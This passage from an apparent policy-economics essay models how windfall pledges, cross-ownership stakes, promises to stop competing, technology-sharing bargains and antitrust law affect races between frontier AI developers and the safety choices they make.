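| 5 developers, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 67% | 20 |
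| 5 developers, μ = 1, e = 1 | 83% | 3 |

Developers are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. In the fourth row, they would sign even if they valued a donation of 100 at only 20 and a rival's success at 50.

Developers that already know their capabilities face a different choice. If the leader gains from a clause, so does everyone else, so only the leader's decision matters. Its best pledge is the smallest one that makes it fully safe:

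t = (1 − s) / (1 − d × s)

where s is now its safety without the clause. The leader gains from this pledge if d is below 1/(1 + s). At s = 0.3, it must value a donation of 100 at 23 or more. A leader that would be fully safe anyway has no reason to sign.

Bova and colleagues conclude that early pledges are credible, because developers would rarely want to leave once they learned their capabilities. This conclusion seems too strong. They show that some late clause would usually attract the leader, but an early signer has already promised the whole prize. If d is 0.4 in their main example (the first row of the table), the leader gets 0.6 under the early clause and s without it, so it would prefer to leave whenever its lead is above 0.3. This happens in 72 percent of races, but in only 16 percent in the third row's closer race. An early pledge is therefore most secure in dangerous races, and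 a leader that is far ahead would keep its promise only if a court enforced it.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to become less willing to sign as huge profits become more likely, whereas Bova and colleagues find that a clause is often easier to agree on late. They differ because a pledge in Bova and colleagues' race model protects the leader from disaster, while O'Keefe and colleagues count benefits such as public goodwill and easier recruitment, which are small next to a windfall. If developers think a disaster is unlikely, they seem more likely to agree to a pledge early.

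### Owning part of a rival

A stake in a rival pays in money, so it works even if the developers share no values. Microsoft, which also develops its own models, holds about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*. Google and Amazon also build their own models, and each has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

Suppose developer A owns a part k of developer B, and A wins a prize V with probability p. Then

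A's payoff = p × V + (1 − p) × k × V − cost

= k × V + p × (1 − k) × V − cost

With a stake of k in a prize worth V, A gets k × V whoever wins, so winning adds only (1 − k) × V. If the stake is 27 percent and the prize is 100, winning adds 73.

If A owns 27 percent of B in the two-developer ratio contest, A's spending falls from 25 to 17.8. B's falls only to 24.4, because B owns nothing of A and still competes for the full 100. If each owned 27 percent of the other, both would spend about 18.3. By this reasoning, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives Microsoft less reason to race OpenAI but does little to restrain OpenAI.

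Which developer owns the stake also matters for safety. In the race model, the leader cuts safety because the developer behind might overtake it. If the developer behind owns 27 percent of the leader, its enmity falls from 1 to 0.73, and a leader that is ahead by 0.3 raises its safety from 0.30 to 0.41. If the leader owns 27 percent of the developer behind, the leader's safety doesn't change.

Investors who own shares in competing developers could have a similar effect. A fund with equal stakes in two developers gains nothing when one takes the prize from the other. But the developers' managers may not act in the fund's interest, particularly when they and their staff hold shares only in their own company.

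Shared ownership can raise or lower research spending. Suppose a project would earn A 10 and take 8 from B. If A owns 27 percent of B, it bears about 2.2 of that loss, so the project is worth about 7.8 to A. If B could instead learn from the project and gain 6, the project would be worth about 11.6 to A. In a theoretical model, López and Vives (2019) found that overlapping ownership increases research when firms learn a lot from one another's findings and reduces it when they learn little. Stakes in rivals might therefore discourage secret capability research and encourage safety research that others can copy. This would be hard to test on frontier developers because there are so few of them.

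### Promising to stop

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 Charter, quoted here from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. Worried about a race without time for precautions, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

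Such a promise could benefit the developer that makes it. In the earlier race with a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.6, the leader's safety was 0.5 and its rival's expected payoff was 0.2. If the rival stops, the leader can be fully safe and the rival's expected payoff doubles to 0.4. But once the leader has slowed down, the rival could restart with a safety just under 0.7, win, and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.7. The promise works only if the leader can be sure that the rival won't do this.

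It is doubtful that anyone could now rely on OpenAI's promise to step aside for another project. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention it, and in its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) names five newer principles as its guide. Leaving the promise out does not revoke it, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and proposes shared safety standards. In late 2025, the 27 forecasters who answered a Metaculus question already gave OpenAI only a 12 percent chance of acting on the promise before 2031.

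### Sharing technology instead of money

A leader could also pay its rival to stay out of the race, but *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft about competing states, explains why payments may fail. If the leader pays everything at once, the rival can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the rival has fallen too far behind to be a threat.

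Suppose a rival expects 40 from racing, and the leader offers 10 a year for as long as the rival stays out. After three years without research, the rival can no longer catch up, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival foresees that it will collect only 30, so it refuses.

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader instead shares some of its discoveries, and the rival gives up the most dangerous line of research. Sharing keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour it. The two sides also avoid duplicating research, and the rival can learn from the leader's mistakes. The bargain leaves the leader ahead, unlike the open publication in Gan's model.

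When being first is very valuable, a bargain is possible only if the gap between the leader and its rival is neither too large nor too small. A leader far ahead has little need for a deal, and a rival close behind may prefer to try to win outright. A bargain can last even if neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. The example is encouraging but hard to interpret, because alliances also gave many states a reason not to build them, and critics argue that civilian help has spread weapons technology.

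Unlike states, companies can make contracts that a court can enforce, so a promised payment between them might hold. But courts may refuse to enforce a contract in which one company pays another not to compete.

### Competition law

Rivals that pool their profits have less reason to offer customers better products or lower prices. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson that had fixed prices and pooled profits. A year later Congress exempted some such arrangements between newspapers from antitrust law, so legislators could presumably do the same for AI developers.

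*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines US antitrust law on joint safety work, such as testing one another's models, reporting incidents, sharing computing power and agreeing to pause. Such work could raise concerns about limits on output, division of markets, price fixing or the exchange of sensitive information. Felstead argues that the possibility of a legal case may deter developers even if the case would fail. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024. Felstead proposes, among other remedies, clearer guidance and new laws modelled on existing rules for joint research. Joint testing seems much easier to defend legally than a profit pool, which does nothing directly for safety.

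The Windfall Clause has an antitrust advantage because one company can sign it alone and no money passes between rivals. The version that Bova and colleagues study is riskier because it takes effect only if every competitor signs and is meant to weaken the competition between them. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that a public fund with large, actively managed stakes in several AI companies could attract antitrust scrutiny.

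The legal concern has an economic basis. In the two-developer ratio contest, giving the loser 25 of the 100 cuts each developer's spending from 25 to 12.5. Some of the lost spending would have gone into racing, but some would have produced things customers want.

### Weaker innovation, free-riders and outsiders

O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the worry that a pledge would weaken innovation by arguing that a signatory keeps at least half of every extra dollar, and that windfall profits are too unlikely to affect its decisions much today. But if a pledge is too remote to weaken innovation, it is also too remote to slow a race. Bova and colleagues avoid this conflict only by treating capability as fixed, so that a pledge can affect only safety. O'Keefe and colleagues argue more persuasively that some loss of innovation may be acceptable when other people bear much of the harm that innovation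 causes.

Free-riding is a problem because a safer race benefits even developers that haven't signed the pledge. Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, which binds nobody until everyone has signed, so no developer can stay out and still enjoy the benefit. But a single refusal stops the plan. If five developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of signing, all five would sign only 59 percent of the time.

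Could the leader sign alone? In the race model it could, because the pledge works through what the rival receives when the leader wins. The rival's enmity becomes

(1 − t) × e + t × d

With a lead of 0.3, e = 1, d = 0.4 and half the prize pledged, this is 0.7. The leader's safety is then 0.43, compared with 0.30 if neither signs and 0.48 if both do. Its payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.34.

But investors may prefer a company that has not pledged its profits. If the pledge costs the leader enough investment to shrink its lead from 0.3 to 0.25, its payoff falls to 0.29, and it would have done better not to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could donate shares instead of cash and give new investors a prior claim on profits. They accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

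A signatory might also try to evade the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of all its subsidiaries, so moving money between them would not help. Selling the technology to an outsider would not help much either, because the sale price counts as profit. They are less confident about stopping a company rich enough to manipulate courts and lawmakers. They suggest, among other things, giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit against them.

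### Disputes over who earned what

The Windfall Clause bases the donation on a company's total profit, so nobody has to work out how much of it came from AI. A company could still lower its reported profit with unnecessary spending, but the gradual rates limit what it would gain. In the first table, a dispute over $10 billion of profit near the $1 trillion line changes the donation by at most $2 billion. If the company instead owed 20 percent of all its profit once it crossed that line, the same dispute could change the donation by $200 billion.

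The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had a cliff of this kind. According to AI Weekly's *Microsoft and OpenAI End Exclusivity* (2026), a declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to its technology. There is no agreed test for AGI, so valuable rights depended on a disputed judgement. The companies removed the clause in April 2026, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The trigger in OpenAI's Charter has the same weakness, because someone would have to estimate a rival's chance of success while the rival's newest systems were still secret.

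Developers might try to make a profit pool fairer by paying each member according to its benchmark scores or sales, but this would restore much of the incentive to race. In the two-developer ratio contest with exact scores, if half the prize goes into a pool, dividing the pool in proportion to score leaves each developer's spending at 25, while dividing it equally cuts spending to 12.5. A stake in a rival avoids the measurement problem because every share of the same class receives the same dividend, whoever did the work.
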